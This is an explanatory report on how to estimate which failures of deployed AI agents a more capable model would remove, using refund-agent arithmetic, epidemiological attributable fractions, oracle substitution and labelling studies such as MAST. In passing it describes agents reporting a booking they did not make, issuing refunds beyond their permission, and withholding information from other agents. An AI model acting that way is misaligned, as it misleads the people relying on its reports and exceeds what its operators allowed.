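# Which failures of deployed AI agents better capabilities would remove

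## What counts as a failure, a cause and an avoidable share

An AI agent is a language model or other AI system that takes steps towards a goal, together with the software that lets it act. Agents write and test code, search the web, edit spreadsheets and answer customers, and they often fail. Some failures look like a lack of ability, as when the agent misreads a page or draws the wrong conclusion from one it read correctly. Others have more to do with an ambiguous request, a broken tool, or a permission the agent should not have had. A company that runs agents would like to know what share of its failures a better model would remove, so that it can decide whether to wait for that model or repair something else. The answer depends heavily on what counts as a failure and as its cause, and researchers use both words in several ways.

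### How a run proceeds

The model in an agent only produces text, including structured requests to use a tool. Everything else passes through the harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory, error messages, retries and checks that surround the model. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the model and harness as a loop. The harness converts a raw signal from the environment, such as a web page or a database reply, into an observation the model can read, and adds the goal, the history and the tool descriptions. The model generates a proposal. The harness decides whether to execute it, carries it out if so, stores the result and starts the next step. The environment is outside both the model and the harness, and holds the actual state, such as order records and files. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, with its full record of steps.

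An agent's final report may differ from what happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying it has booked the flight. The outcome that counts is whether the database holds a reservation. A scorer, which Anthropic calls a "grader", checks the outcome, the record of the run, or both. In practice, a failure is whatever the scorer rejects, and this definition causes problems later in this report.

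### A refund, and where it can go wrong

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an online shop with 1,000 orders, 15 tools and a written policy, and uses a language model to play the customers. One customer might want to return a water bottle and get back the $54.04 she paid. The shop's policy, reprinted in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), requires the agent to authenticate her by email or by name and postcode, list the details of the return, and get an explicit yes before it changes anything. In a good run, the agent looks up the customer, opens the order, confirms that the bottle arrived, and states the amount and the payment method. After she says yes, it calls the return tool with the right order and item numbers, reads the reply, and tells her what happened.

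That short errand can fail in at least seven places.

- Perception: the agent copies the item number from the neighbouring line, or opens the account of somebody with a similar name. One of the refund tasks in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) sets exactly this trap, with two customer accounts that look alike.
- Reasoning: the facts are all in front of the agent and it draws the wrong conclusion. In τ-bench a customer wanted to swap a lamp for a less bright one, preferably with an AC adapter, and GPT-4o failed to work out which lamp in the inventory fitted.
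- Missing knowledge: the shop does not take back opened bottles, say, but that rule is in neither the prompt nor the tools, and the model has no other way of knowing it.
- Instructions: the request itself is unclear. Of 40 failed GPT-4o runs that Yao and colleagues read by hand, 4 came down to a typo or an ambiguity in the instructions for the simulated customer.
- Tools and environment: the refund service times out, or the right tool does not exist. In one enterprise task the user asks for a goodwill credit that no connected tool can issue, and the only correct reply is one that does not confirm it.
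- Authorisation: the refund tool accepts $400 although the agent may grant only $100 on its own. Paying out is then a scope violation, an action within the agent's power but outside its permission, and the agent may have read and reasoned without a slip on the way there. The τ-bench software blocks some breaches of policy and leaves others for the agent to avoid.
- Scoring: the agent handles the return properly and the scorer rejects it, or the reverse. The τ-bench scorer compares the final database with the expected one, so, as its designers admit, it can pass a return that the agent made without the customer's yes.

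These places are easy to confuse from outside. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, observes that engineers often mistake an ambiguous prompt for bad reasoning, and an unstable tool for faulty model logic. Diagnosis is harder still because agents can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, where an ordinary program would stop with an error at the point of failure.

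### What a cause label claims

A failure mode is a recurring way in which runs go wrong, described by what is visible in the record, such as "refunded the wrong order." A cause label, such as "perception error," is the category of cause that an annotator or a model assigns to a failed run. The cause has to be inferred from the failure, and annotators do not all infer the same one.

Suppose an agent opens the wrong account at step two. At step six the customer mentions an address that does not match the account, but the agent carries on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the earliest step at which the state went wrong, which is clearly step two, from the step whose correction would have avoided the failure, which an annotator could reasonably place at step six. *ReCast* (2026) makes the second idea exact. It defines step *t* as a decisive error if the run succeeds when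 the action at *t* is replaced with a correct one, everything before it is kept fixed, and the agent is re-run from there. The root cause is the earliest decisive error.

Few annotators do the re-run for every case. The annotators for *TrajAudit* (2026) marked the earliest decisive error in failed coding runs and reached a kappa of 0.78 (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They then tried the correction on a sample of 30. The paper takes the result as support for the labels but concedes that it does not show that the marked step was the only cause.

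The cause assigned to a failure also depends partly on labelling conventions. Under the labelling prompt in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), a failure involving a broken environment or a wrong scorer counts as a non-model fault even if the agent also made a mistake. *Co-Harness* (2026) gives its labelling model six causes to choose from. Five are parts of the harness, and the sixth, "agent_error", covers anything the model itself gets wrong, so a tally of these labels can't show how many failures were perceptual.

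### The avoidable share

A more useful quantity asks what happens when something actually improves. Let F₀ be the present failure rate, and F₁ the failure rate after one stated improvement with everything else held fixed. Then

avoidable share = (F₀ − F₁) / F₀

If a refund agent fails on 200 of 1,000 requests, and on 150 of the same 1,000 after its operator swaps in a newer model, the avoidable share for that swap is (0.20 − 0.15) / 0.20, or 25%. A capability failure is one that a more capable model would have avoided with everything else unchanged. The 25% is therefore an estimate of the capability failures the swap removes, minus any new failures it introduces, as a share of the original failures. It applies only to that newer model, and a better one might remove more.

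Suppose annotators had labeled 100 of the original 200 failures "reasoning". Better reasoning might still remove fewer than half of the failures, because the label records only what went wrong. The available improvement might not have corrected the error, the same run might then have hit a second error, and the improvement might cause new failures elsewhere.

In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) ran four models on nine benchmarks, nearly 0.9 million runs in all, changing one component at a time. They finalised the cause labels before looking at the effect of any change. Of 1,920 labelled failures, 730 (38%) were labelled as execution errors, such as a failed tool call. The obvious remedy is a richer harness that returns the error message and allows up to three retries. It raised the score in 20.8% of those 730 cases, or about 8% of all the labelled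 failures. The same harness also raised the score in 39 of the 586 cases labelled as missing factual knowledge, where it was not expected to help, though some of those gains may be luck on a second attempt. The labels are also doubtful, since an author who rechecked 20 of them on the spreadsheet benchmark, where execution errors dominate, confirmed only 7.

The avoidable share should subtract any new failures that a change causes. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a harness change may fix one recurring failure and introduce others. Jin and colleagues counted both effects over 85,392 paired runs and found that the richer harness turned 3,886 failures into successes and 2,340 successes into failures. Total failures fell from 45,484 to 43,938, an avoidable share of 3.4%. Counting only the failures it fixed would have given 8.5%.

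A change can cut one failure mode by more than half while hardly changing the total failure rate. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compares one model, GLM, in two harnesses. GLM acted too early in 66% of cases in the first harness and 29% in the second. But in the second harness it took no action at all in another 37% of cases, so the total hardly changed.

### Model, harness and task

The phrase "one stated improvement" matters because people confuse three different kinds of improvement. The refund agent might get a more able model, which reads the order page and the policy more accurately. It might get a better harness, which shows the order in a cleaner format or returns a readable message when the refund tool rejects a call. Or its operator might clarify the task and the environment by writing down the rule on opened bottles, connecting a tool for goodwill credits, and setting up a real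 route to Finance. Zhang and colleagues argue for crossed comparisons, in which the experimenter changes the model while holding the harness fixed, and vice versa, because a single benchmark score combines the effects of both.

CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research, shows how large the non-model share of failures can be. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. A researcher then found that the scorer rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed the bugs and switched to a less constrained harness, the score rose to 95%. The failure rate fell from 58% to 5%, an avoidable share of 91% with no change to the model. Anthropic reports only the combined effect of the changes, so it is unclear how much of that 91% came from the harness,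 the tasks or the scorer.

More than one of the three improvements can prevent the same failure, so their shares need not add up to 100%. In *It's Not the Capability* (2026), two capable models had 26 failures between them under the more elaborate harnesses, and 25 of those were breaches of the required output format. The paper attributes these to the harness, which seems fair. But a model with better control over its format would also have avoided them, so they are capability failures too under the definition above.

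Perception failures are even harder to tell apart from reasoning failures, because both happen inside the model. A current model takes in a screenshot or a block of text and produces its next action in one pass through the same network, with no separate stage that first records what it saw. If an agent refunds the wrong order, it may have misread the order number, or it may have read the number correctly and inferred that the customer meant the other order. The log contains the same tool call in both cases. The model's written reasoning helps somewhat, but it comes from the same process and may repeat the misreading with no sign of an error.

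Jin and colleagues could not separate misreading the statement from faulty inference in failures on research-level mathematics questions whose answer options differ only in fine conditions of a theorem. Two models labelled the 305 failures by cause and agreed on 73% of them, but this agreement was barely above chance (kappa 0.08). The researchers dropped that benchmark from every analysis by cause.

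### One setting at a time

Even when the improvement is specified, F₀ depends on which tasks the agent gets. With the same kind of harness, GPT-4o succeeded on 61.2% of the retail tasks in τ-bench and 33.2% of the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues also ran both sets with the written policy deleted from the prompt, so comparing the results shows how much supplying missing knowledge reduces failures. In retail, where common sense covers most of the rules, supplying the policy lowered GPT-4o's failure rate from 43.2% to 38.8%, an avoidable share of 10%. In the airline tasks, which have specific rules on baggage and cabin classes, supplying the policy lowered the same model's failure rate from 89.2% to 66.8%, a share of 25%.

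This sensitivity is unlikely to fade as models improve. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call current capabilities "jagged" in the *International AI Safety Report*, meaning that leading systems do some difficult tasks well but fail at simpler ones, such as counting the objects in an image. Any change in the mix of tasks people give agents therefore changes the failure rate, and that mix does change.

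The scorer matters at least as much. In one of Jin and colleagues' tests, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered questions about passages of text. It scored 10.7 out of 100 when the scorer required the exact answer string, and 96.1 on the same saved runs when the scorer accepted any short response containing the answer. An 18-word instruction to give the shortest possible answer removed 74% of the failures under the strict scorer but about 13% under the lenient one, where the score changed by half a point, which may well be noise.

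A faulty scorer can also make the avoidable share negative. Anthropic mentions tasks from the evaluation group METR that told agents to reach a stated score, while the scorer required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it. On tasks like these, upgrading to a model that follows instructions better increases the failure rate.

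## Why the shares of different causes do not add up

Suppose the refund agent misreads something in 20% of runs, draws a wrong conclusion in 30%, and meets a broken tool or some other environment fault in 10%. Any one of these faults fails the run. The three are independent, so a run with a misreading is no more likely than any other to contain a reasoning fault. The figures are made up and real agents are messier, but even in this simple case, there are several different answers to how much perception matters.

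### Three independent faults

A run succeeds only if it escapes all three faults, which has probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504. So 49.6% of runs fail, or 496 in every 1,000. They divide up like this:

| Faults in the run | Probability | Failed runs per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception only | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.9 | 126 |
| Reasoning only | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9 | 216 |
| Environment only | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1 | 56 |
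| Perception and reasoning | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 | 54 |
| Perception and environment | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1 | 14 |
| Reasoning and environment | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1 | 24 |
| All three | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 | 6 |

Perfect perception would prevent only the 126 failures in which perception was the sole fault. The failure rate would fall from 49.6% to 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 37%, so the avoidable share of failures is (0.496 − 0.37) / 0.496, or 25%. Perfect reasoning would lower the failure rate to 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%, avoiding 44% of failures. A faultless environment would lower the rate to 44%, avoiding 11% of failures.

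With both perfect perception and perfect reasoning, only the 10% of runs with an environment fault would still fail. The two improvements together would remove (0.496 − 0.10) / 0.496, or 80%, of failures, although their separate shares, 25% and 44%, add up to only 69%. The difference comes from the 54 runs with both a perception fault and a reasoning fault, which neither improvement would fix alone.

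If an annotator marks every fault in each of the 496 failed runs, she finds a perception fault in 200 (40%), a reasoning fault in 300 (60%) and an environment fault in 100 (20%). These shares add up to 121% before rounding, because 98 runs contain more than one fault and are counted more than once. The avoidable shares of the three single repairs add up to only 80%, because no single repair saves any of those 98 runs.

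She could make the shares add up to 100% by giving each run only one label, for example by checking for perception, reasoning and environment faults in that order and recording the first one she finds. She would then report 40% for perception, 48% for reasoning and 11% for environment. The perception figure would still overstate the benefit of better perception, because perfect perception would remove only 25% of the failures.

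### Causes that need each other

Epidemiologists have argued about this problem for decades. Their attributable fraction is the share of disease cases that would disappear without a given exposure, so it has the same formula as the avoidable share. Much of the modern thinking goes back to *Causes* (1976), in which Rothman tried to connect philosophers' ideas of cause with the quantities epidemiologists measure. The educational note *types of causes* quotes his definition, under which a cause may act "alone or in conjunction with other causes". A sufficient cause is a complete set of conditions that inevitably produces the disease, and each condition in the set is a component cause. The philosopher Mackie (1965) had described something similar in the case of a house fire started by a short circuit. The short circuit needed other conditions, such as flammable material nearby, and a fire could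 have started in some other way.

*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives an example with invented rates of head and neck cancer. Per 100,000 person-years, there is 1 case among people who neither smoke nor drink, 4 among those who only smoke, 3 among those who only drink, and 12 among those who do both. If the people who do both didn't smoke, their rate would be 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of their 12 cases, or 75%. If they didn't drink, their rate would be 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%. The two shares add up to 142%.

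The surplus comes from cases that require both exposures. Of the 12 cases, 1 would occur anyway, smoking alone adds 3, alcohol alone adds 2, and the other 6 need smoking and alcohol together. Removing either exposure prevents those 6, so both fractions include them. Rothman and Greenland conclude that the sum of such fractions has no upper limit, because one cancer can have several causes. They use this to rebut critics of a 1970s proposal by scientists at the US National Institutes of Health that workplace exposures caused as much as 40% of cancer. The critics had objected that smoking, diet and alcohol already accounted for most of the 100%.

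The shares can therefore sum to less or more than 100%. In the refund example, each fault is enough to cause a failure by itself, so repairing one doesn't save a run that has both, and the shares sum to less than 100%. When a failure needs two faults together, repairing either one prevents it, so both repairs get full credit and the sum can exceed 100%. Agents do have failures of this second kind. Suppose the shop holds two accounts that look alike, and the agent skips the email check and issues a wrong refund. Either merging the duplicate accounts or using a more careful model would have prevented it.

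A small avoidable share therefore does not show that a cause was absent from the rest of the failures. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes how people have taken attributable fractions of about 25% for the main breast cancer risk factors to mean that the other 75% has no known cause. The same mistake is easy to make with the refund agent, where perfect perception removes 25% of failures but another 15% also contain a perception fault. As the paper recounts, the epidemiologists Greenland and Robins distinguish excess cases, which would not have occurred without the exposure, from etiologic cases, in which the exposure played a part.

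An attributable fraction also depends on which other factors vary. Rothman and Greenland borrow an example about fowl whose legs turn yellow only if they have the right genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees yellow legs in only one and attributes the color to genes. Another farmer, who owns only that strain and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, attributes it to diet. Similarly, a company that tries five models on one clumsy refund tool could notice differences between models, while one that runs a single model on five tools could notice differences between the tools.

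### When a hard task causes both faults, or one causes the other

So far the three faults have been independent. If perception faults still affect 20% of runs and reasoning faults 30%, but 70% of the runs with a perception fault also have a reasoning fault, then 140 of every 1,000 runs have both, and 200 + 300 − 140 = 360 have at least one. Environment faults, still independent at 10%, cause 64 of the remaining 640 runs to fail. That makes 424 failures, a rate of 42.4%.

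The overlap may have a common cause, which makes several errors more likely without any of them causing another. For example, an order page with sixty nearly identical lines is hard to read and also hard to reason about, even for an agent that reads it perfectly. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 tasks are hard, and half of these produce a perception fault and 70% a reasoning fault, independently. That gives 200 perception faults, 280 reasoning faults and 140 runs with both. If the 600 easy tasks add 20 reasoning faults and no perception faults, the numbers match the totals.

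Perfect perception does not prevent the 300 reasoning faults here. It lowers the failure rate from 42.4% to 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 37%, so the share of failures it avoids is (0.424 − 0.37) / 0.424, or 13%.

The other explanation is a cascade, in which one error makes further errors in the same run more likely. The agent opens the wrong account, finds no water bottle in it, and concludes that the customer must mean some other item. The 800 runs without a perception fault contain 300 − 140 = 160 reasoning faults, a rate of 20%. If misreading raises that rate to 70% in the other runs, perfect perception would bring it back to 20% in every run. The failure rate would then fall to 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%, and the avoidable share would be (0.424 − 0.28) / 0.424, or 34%.

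| | Common cause | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs with a perception fault | 200 of 424 (47%) | 200 of 424 (47%) |
| Failed runs with a reasoning fault | 300 of 424 (71%) | 300 of 424 (71%) |
| Failed runs with an environment fault | 100 of 424 (24%) | 100 of 424 (24%) |
| Failure rate after perfect perception | 37% | 28% |
| Avoidable share of perfect perception | 13% | 34% |

Each run has the same labels in both cases, so even error-free labels alone cannot determine the avoidable share. That share could also be higher than 34%, because the 34% figure assumes that runs with a misreading would otherwise have had the ordinary 20% rate of reasoning faults. If none of them would have had one, the share would be 42%.

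If hard tasks are to blame, making them easier may work better than repairing either fault. Suppose the shop redesigns its order page so that the hard tasks become as easy as the others. Perception faults disappear, reasoning faults drop to 1 run in 30, and the failure rate falls to 1 − (29/30) × 0.9 = 13%, which removes 69% of the failures. An annotator choosing between "perception" and "reasoning" would have no label for this repair.

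### Masking and compensation

In practice, the annotator often can't see every fault, though this section has so far assumed she can. An earlier error can mask a later one, which appears only when somebody fixes the first. For example, the refund agent copies the wrong order number, the lookup fails, and the agent gives up. The annotator doesn't see that the agent would also have misapplied the refund policy, because it never got that far.

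In the example with three independent faults, each run might stop at its first fault, in the order perception, reasoning, environment. The log of 1,000 runs would then contain 200 perception failures, 240 reasoning failures and 56 environment failures. With perfect perception, the next 1,000 runs would produce 300 reasoning failures and 70 environment failures. Reasoning would be no worse, but its failure count would rise by a quarter because perception failures would no longer hide 60 of the reasoning faults. A manager who watched only the reasoning count might well roll back the improvement in perception.

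Compensation, where one component makes up for another's error, works the other way. For example, an agent copies the wrong order number, but rereads the page when the refund tool's reply shows that the order belongs to a different customer. If checks like this rescue half of the runs with a misreading, only 10% of runs still have a harmful one, even though the model misreads as often as before. The failure rate is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 43.3%. Perfect perception would still lower it to 37%, but that removes only 15% of failures, compared with 25% before.

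Compensation of this sort depends on both the model and the harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared ten pairs of runs, each pair with the same model and task but different harnesses, and coded 192 failure signals and the agent's response to each. Agents responded with diagnosis or repair 81% of the time in successful runs and 56% of the time in failed runs. But the outcome usually depended on whether the harness had passed the failure on to the model in a usable form. Ten pairs is a small sample, but the mechanism is plausible because a model can't repair an error it has no information about.

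### Replacing a component with the right answer

If labels cannot show what share of failures is avoidable, measuring that share requires an experiment. Oracle substitution is one that can be run before the improvement exists. The experimenter replaces one component's output with the correct answer and measures how much the whole system improves.

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) used people as the oracle for a system that captions photographs in three stages. A visual detector lists words for what it detects in the picture, a language model turns the words into 500 candidate captions without using the picture, and a reranker picks the caption that fits the picture best. For 1,000 images, paid online workers corrected the output of a stage, the researchers ran the remaining stages on the corrected output, and other workers judged the final caption.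 The paper credits Parikh and Zitnick with swapping human input into vision systems in 2011 to find the weakest part.

| Stage corrected | Satisfactory captions | Avoidable share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 24% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 4% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 37% |
| All three | 86.9% | 69% |

The shares in the last column are calculated from the starting failure rate of 42.2%. The shares of failures removed by each of the three corrections alone add up to 65%, while all three together remove 69%, so this system leans slightly towards the refund agent's pattern of runs with two faults. Similarly, Nushi and colleagues explain that the language model's share is only 4% because most captions with bad language also had other faults.

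The reranker mattered at least as much as the visual detector, contrary to what the system's designers had expected. The reranker comes last and can compensate for earlier mistakes if at least one decent caption is among its top ten, which was true for about 81% of the images.

After one of the corrections, in which workers fixed only the activities in the detector's word list, the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8% to 57.1%. A difference of seven images in 1,000 could easily be chance, but individual captions show how a correction can make the output worse. Given a correct list of activities, the language model could produce "A woman holding an office". In another case, workers removed a computer that was not prominent in the picture, and the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and wrote about a person instead. Nushi and colleagues point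 out that engineers may tune a later component to suppress the errors of an earlier one, so that the later component handles correct input badly.

*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows that improving one model can make the models that use its output perform worse, even after engineers retrain them. The effect appeared in a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians. Changes that are safe individually can also cause harm when combined. The system in *MedForge-RSI* (2026), which detects faked medical images and revises its own instructions, accepted seven such changes in one batch. Afterwards it recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, and ten more rounds of revision did not undo the shift.

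The best-known use of oracles for sorting errors by type is *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolbox for object detectors, which are programs that draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. *TIDE* divides a detector's mistakes into six types, such as a well-placed box with the wrong name or a box around empty background. An oracle for each type corrects the name, moves the box or deletes it, and the toolbox recomputes the detector's score, which runs from 0 to 100. The gain measures how much that type of error lowered the score.

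The gains from fixing different kinds of error don't add up either. Mask R-CNN, a widely used object detector, scored 58.1 out of 100 in one test. Removing all its false boxes would add 15.9 points, and removing the penalty for missed objects would add 17.8. Adding both gains to the original score gives 91.8, but making both changes together raises the score to 100. The extra 8.2 points come partly from the scoring formula, in which removing false boxes adds more points when the detector misses fewer objects.

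An oracle's gain also doesn't predict what a real improvement will achieve. Mask scoring, for example, was meant to help Mask R-CNN place its outlines better. It reduced the points lost to bad placement from 9.3 to 7.8, but the points lost to wrong labels, background mistaken for objects, and missed objects all rose, and the overall score increased by only 0.2.

An error type in TIDE also doesn't show which part of the detector to repair. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) found that the errors TIDE classes as placement errors mostly come from the part of the detector that names objects. Bolya and colleagues found that 50 of Mask R-CNN's 100 most confident background errors came from bad annotations in the answer key. If an oracle corrects these errors, the measured gain includes improvement that would come from fixing the annotations, not the detector.

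Nushi and colleagues also needed components whose outputs a person could read and correct, such as the word list in the captioning system. An agent that perceives and reasons inside a single network has no such output. If an experimenter gives it a perfect description of the screen instead, that also changes the form of the input it reasons from.

### Dividing the credit

When a company makes improvements one after another, the share of failures each one removes depends on the order, even though the end result is the same. In the example with three independent faults, suppose the operator fully fixes perception first, then reasoning, then the environment. Failures per 1,000 runs go from 496 to 370, then to 100, then to none. Fixing perception removes 126 failures (25%), reasoning 270 (54%) and the environment 100 (20%). In the reverse order, failures go from 496 to 440, then to 200, then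 to none, so fixing the environment removes 11%, reasoning 48% and perception 40%.

In this example, the last repair gets credit for every run that still needed it. Bolya and colleagues found the same bias in an older toolkit for object detectors, which fixed one error type after another and kept each fix in place. It fixed background errors second to last, and they looked like the main problem. When the researchers swapped the order of background and naming errors, the apparent contribution of background errors shrank drastically, although the detector had made the same mistakes.

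Epidemiologists call the share credited to a cause at each step its sequential attributable fraction. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* defines it as the share of cases avoided by removing a set of causes plus one more, minus the share avoided by removing the set alone. For perception, taken after reasoning, this is 80% − 44% = 36%.

The usual way to avoid choosing an order is to average over all of them. *Approaches to quantify the contribution of multiple anemia risk factors* explains that Eide and Gefeller proposed this for diseases, calling the results average attributable fractions. The method is the same as the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a group's joint gain among its members. Three faults have six possible orders. Perception's share is 25% in the two orders where it comes first, 36% after reasoning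 alone, 28% after the environment alone, and 40% in the two where it comes last. Its average share is 33%. The averages for reasoning and the environment are 52% and 16%, and the three add up to 100% before rounding.

When any one fault is enough to fail a run, splitting each failed run equally among its faults is a simpler way to get these numbers. Perception's share is all of the 126 runs where it is the only fault, half of the 54 it shares with reasoning, half of the 14 it shares with the environment, and a third of the 6 with all three. That makes 162, or 33% of 496.

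With a Shapley allocation, the shares add up with no failure counted twice or left out, and no cause gets a larger share because it is fixed last. But the shares divide the credit for fixing all the causes together. Perception's share is 33%, while perfect perception on its own would remove 25% of failures.

The Shapley average also depends on what causes the faults. In the version with overlapping faults, perception's share is 29% if hard tasks cause both kinds of fault and 40% if misreading causes the extra reasoning faults, even though the labels are identical in both cases. Calculating the average requires knowing what would happen after each possible combination of repairs, and the labels don't contain that information.

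Each additional cause also doubles the number of combinations to estimate. *Metabolic syndrome and liver fibrosis in nondiabetic MASLD*, a medical study of 1,306 people, needed estimates for 32 combinations to divide an effect among five components. No component's contribution differed significantly from zero, and the paper presents the resulting ranking as only descriptive.

Bolya and colleagues object to crediting fixes in sequence for a more practical reason. Engineers never eliminate all of one error type before starting on the next, so measuring the gain from a fix that follows a perfect fix assumes a situation that won't occur. Shapley averages also include gains measured in that situation. The gain from making each available repair to the current agent is more relevant to an operator choosing what to repair next.

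## What studies that label failed runs by cause have found

Most published figures on why agents fail come from researchers who read the records of runs and sort what went wrong into categories. As the refund arithmetic showed, these counts alone aren't enough to work out what share of failures better capabilities would remove, but they make up much of the available evidence. The larger studies disagree about which failures are most common, and a good part of the disagreement comes from differences in the systems and tasks each team picked.

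### How a labelling study works

The researchers first collect runs, usually by giving agents tasks from existing benchmarks. A few people read some of the records, note what went wrong, and sort the failures into categories, which they merge or split until further reading reveals no new kinds of failure. Several annotators then label the same sample separately. If they agree well enough, the researchers give a language model the category definitions and some worked examples, and it labels the remaining runs.

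Raw percentage agreement is a poor measure here, because most failure modes are absent from most runs, and two annotators who mostly write "absent" will mostly agree. Suppose two annotators check 100 failed refund runs for a perception error. Each finds one in 10 runs, but only 5 of those are the same runs. They agree on 90 runs out of 100, which sounds good. But two people who each marked 10 runs at random would agree on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the distance between chance and perfect agreement the annotators covered:

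kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A high kappa means the annotators apply the definitions the same way, but they could both be wrong about the cause.

### MAST and its 14 failure modes

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of this kind. It covers systems in which several agents take different roles and talk to one another. ChatDev, for example, simulates a software company, with agents playing the chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester. Six experts read 150 runs from five such systems. The records averaged over 15,000 lines, and each expert spent more than 20 hours on them. This work produced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which sorts 14 failure modes into three groups. OpenAI's o1 then labelled 1,642 runs from seven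 systems on coding, mathematics and general tasks. Those runs used models released between 2023 and early 2025.

| Group | Failure modes, with their share of all labels | Total |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps 15.7%; not recognising when to stop 12.4%; disobeying the task specification 11.8%; losing the conversation history 2.8%; disobeying the assigned role 1.5% | 44.2% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Acting differently from one's own reasoning 13.2%; drifting off the task 7.4%; not asking for clarification 6.8%; restarting the conversation 2.2%; ignoring another agent's input 1.9%; withholding information 0.85% | 32.3% |
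| Task verification | Checking incorrectly 9.1%; checking partly or not at all 8.2%; stopping too early 6.2% | 23.5% |

The shares add up to 100% even though one run can carry several labels, so they are shares of labels rather than of failed runs. The 1,642 runs also include successful ones. In one set of 100 ChatDev runs, the annotating model found repeated steps in 96.

The kappa of 0.88 usually cited for MAST comes from 15 runs. Three annotators labelled five runs at a time, discussed their disagreements for about ten hours in total, and rewrote the definitions between rounds. The figure therefore measures agreement among people who had just settled the definitions together. A fairer test, on two systems not used to build the list, gave a kappa of 0.79, which is still high. The o1 annotator matched the human labels on 94% of judgements, with a kappa of 0.77, which implies that chance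 alone would have produced about 74% agreement. The model missed 23% of the failure modes that the human annotators had marked.

### Would better models empty the list?

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better base models will not be enough to fix all 14 failure modes in MAST, because even capable individuals can fail in a badly organised group. Later papers have been less careful to label this a conjecture. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), for example, quotes the sentence as something the study "finds". The conjecture is also hard to refute as worded, because it would be true if even one mode remained. It would be more useful to know what share of failures better models would leave.

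Cemri and colleagues built their list in a way that favours the conjecture. They looked for patterns that better design, coordination or checking could improve, and they deliberately made one of their main sets of coding tasks fairly easy. Their "system design" group also includes failures that a more able model might well avoid. When a user asked ChatDev for a Wordle game with no fixed word bank, it still wrote one with a fixed list. They take this as a sign that the system is badly designed for interpreting requests. But a model that follows instructions poorly would have produced the same result, and they concede elsewhere that disobeying a specification can come from the design, the prompt or the model.

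The researchers' own repairs are a better test. In ChatDev, one repair rewrote the role prompts so that only senior agents could close a discussion. The other changed the workflow so that work continued until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that every review was satisfied. In AG2, where agents solve mathematics problems together, one repair used a prompt with a checking step, and the other reorganized the agents into three roles. Within each row of this table the model stayed the same, and the last column gives the avoidable share for the better of the two repairs.

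| System and tasks | Success before | Better prompts | New workflow or roles | Best avoidable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, 32 small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% | 21% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval coding problems | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% | 18% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, 200 maths problems | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.50% | 33% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, the same problems | 84.25% | 89.00% | 88.83% | 30% |

So the better repair removed between a fifth and a third of the failures without a better model. That is a useful gain, although for ChatDev on small programs it amounts to five more working programs out of 32, and the new roles had no detectable effect with GPT-4. The results support the claim that design matters, but they don't show whether a better model would also have removed those failures, or the majority that survived the repairs.

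In the same study, the team also ran ChatDev and MetaGPT, another simulated software company, with a weak model, CodeLlama 7B, and a stronger one, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, for 100 runs in each combination. With the stronger model, the total number of failure labels was 293 instead of 801 in ChatDev and 213 instead of 580 in MetaGPT. That is a 63% drop in both systems, even though the labels supposedly describe how the agents are organised.

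The results for individual failure modes are more mixed. In ChatDev, the stronger model cut runs with lost conversation history from 46 to 1 and runs that drifted off the task from 76 to 9. But repeated steps stayed almost constant (97 and 96), as did failures to recognise when to stop (97 and 94). These last two may be faults of design in ChatDev, but in MetaGPT the same change of model cut repeated steps from 99 to 35 and stopping failures from 76 to 3. How far a better model removes a failure mode therefore depends on the system around the model, and the label "failed to stop" covers both failures that the stronger model mostly removed and failures that it didn't.

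Failures labelled as system-design faults also become more common on harder tasks, even when the design stays the same. Cemri and colleagues report that AG2, using the same model for both, averaged 0.53 of these labels per run on school-level mathematics and 1.19 on olympiad problems.

### Errors that a run survives

An agent can make a labelled error and still finish the task. In about 30 MetaGPT runs, Cemri and colleagues found that agents disobeyed specifications in 33% of the successful runs and 17% of the failed ones. The sample is too small to support firm conclusions, but an error that is more common in successful runs is a poor candidate for the cause of failure.

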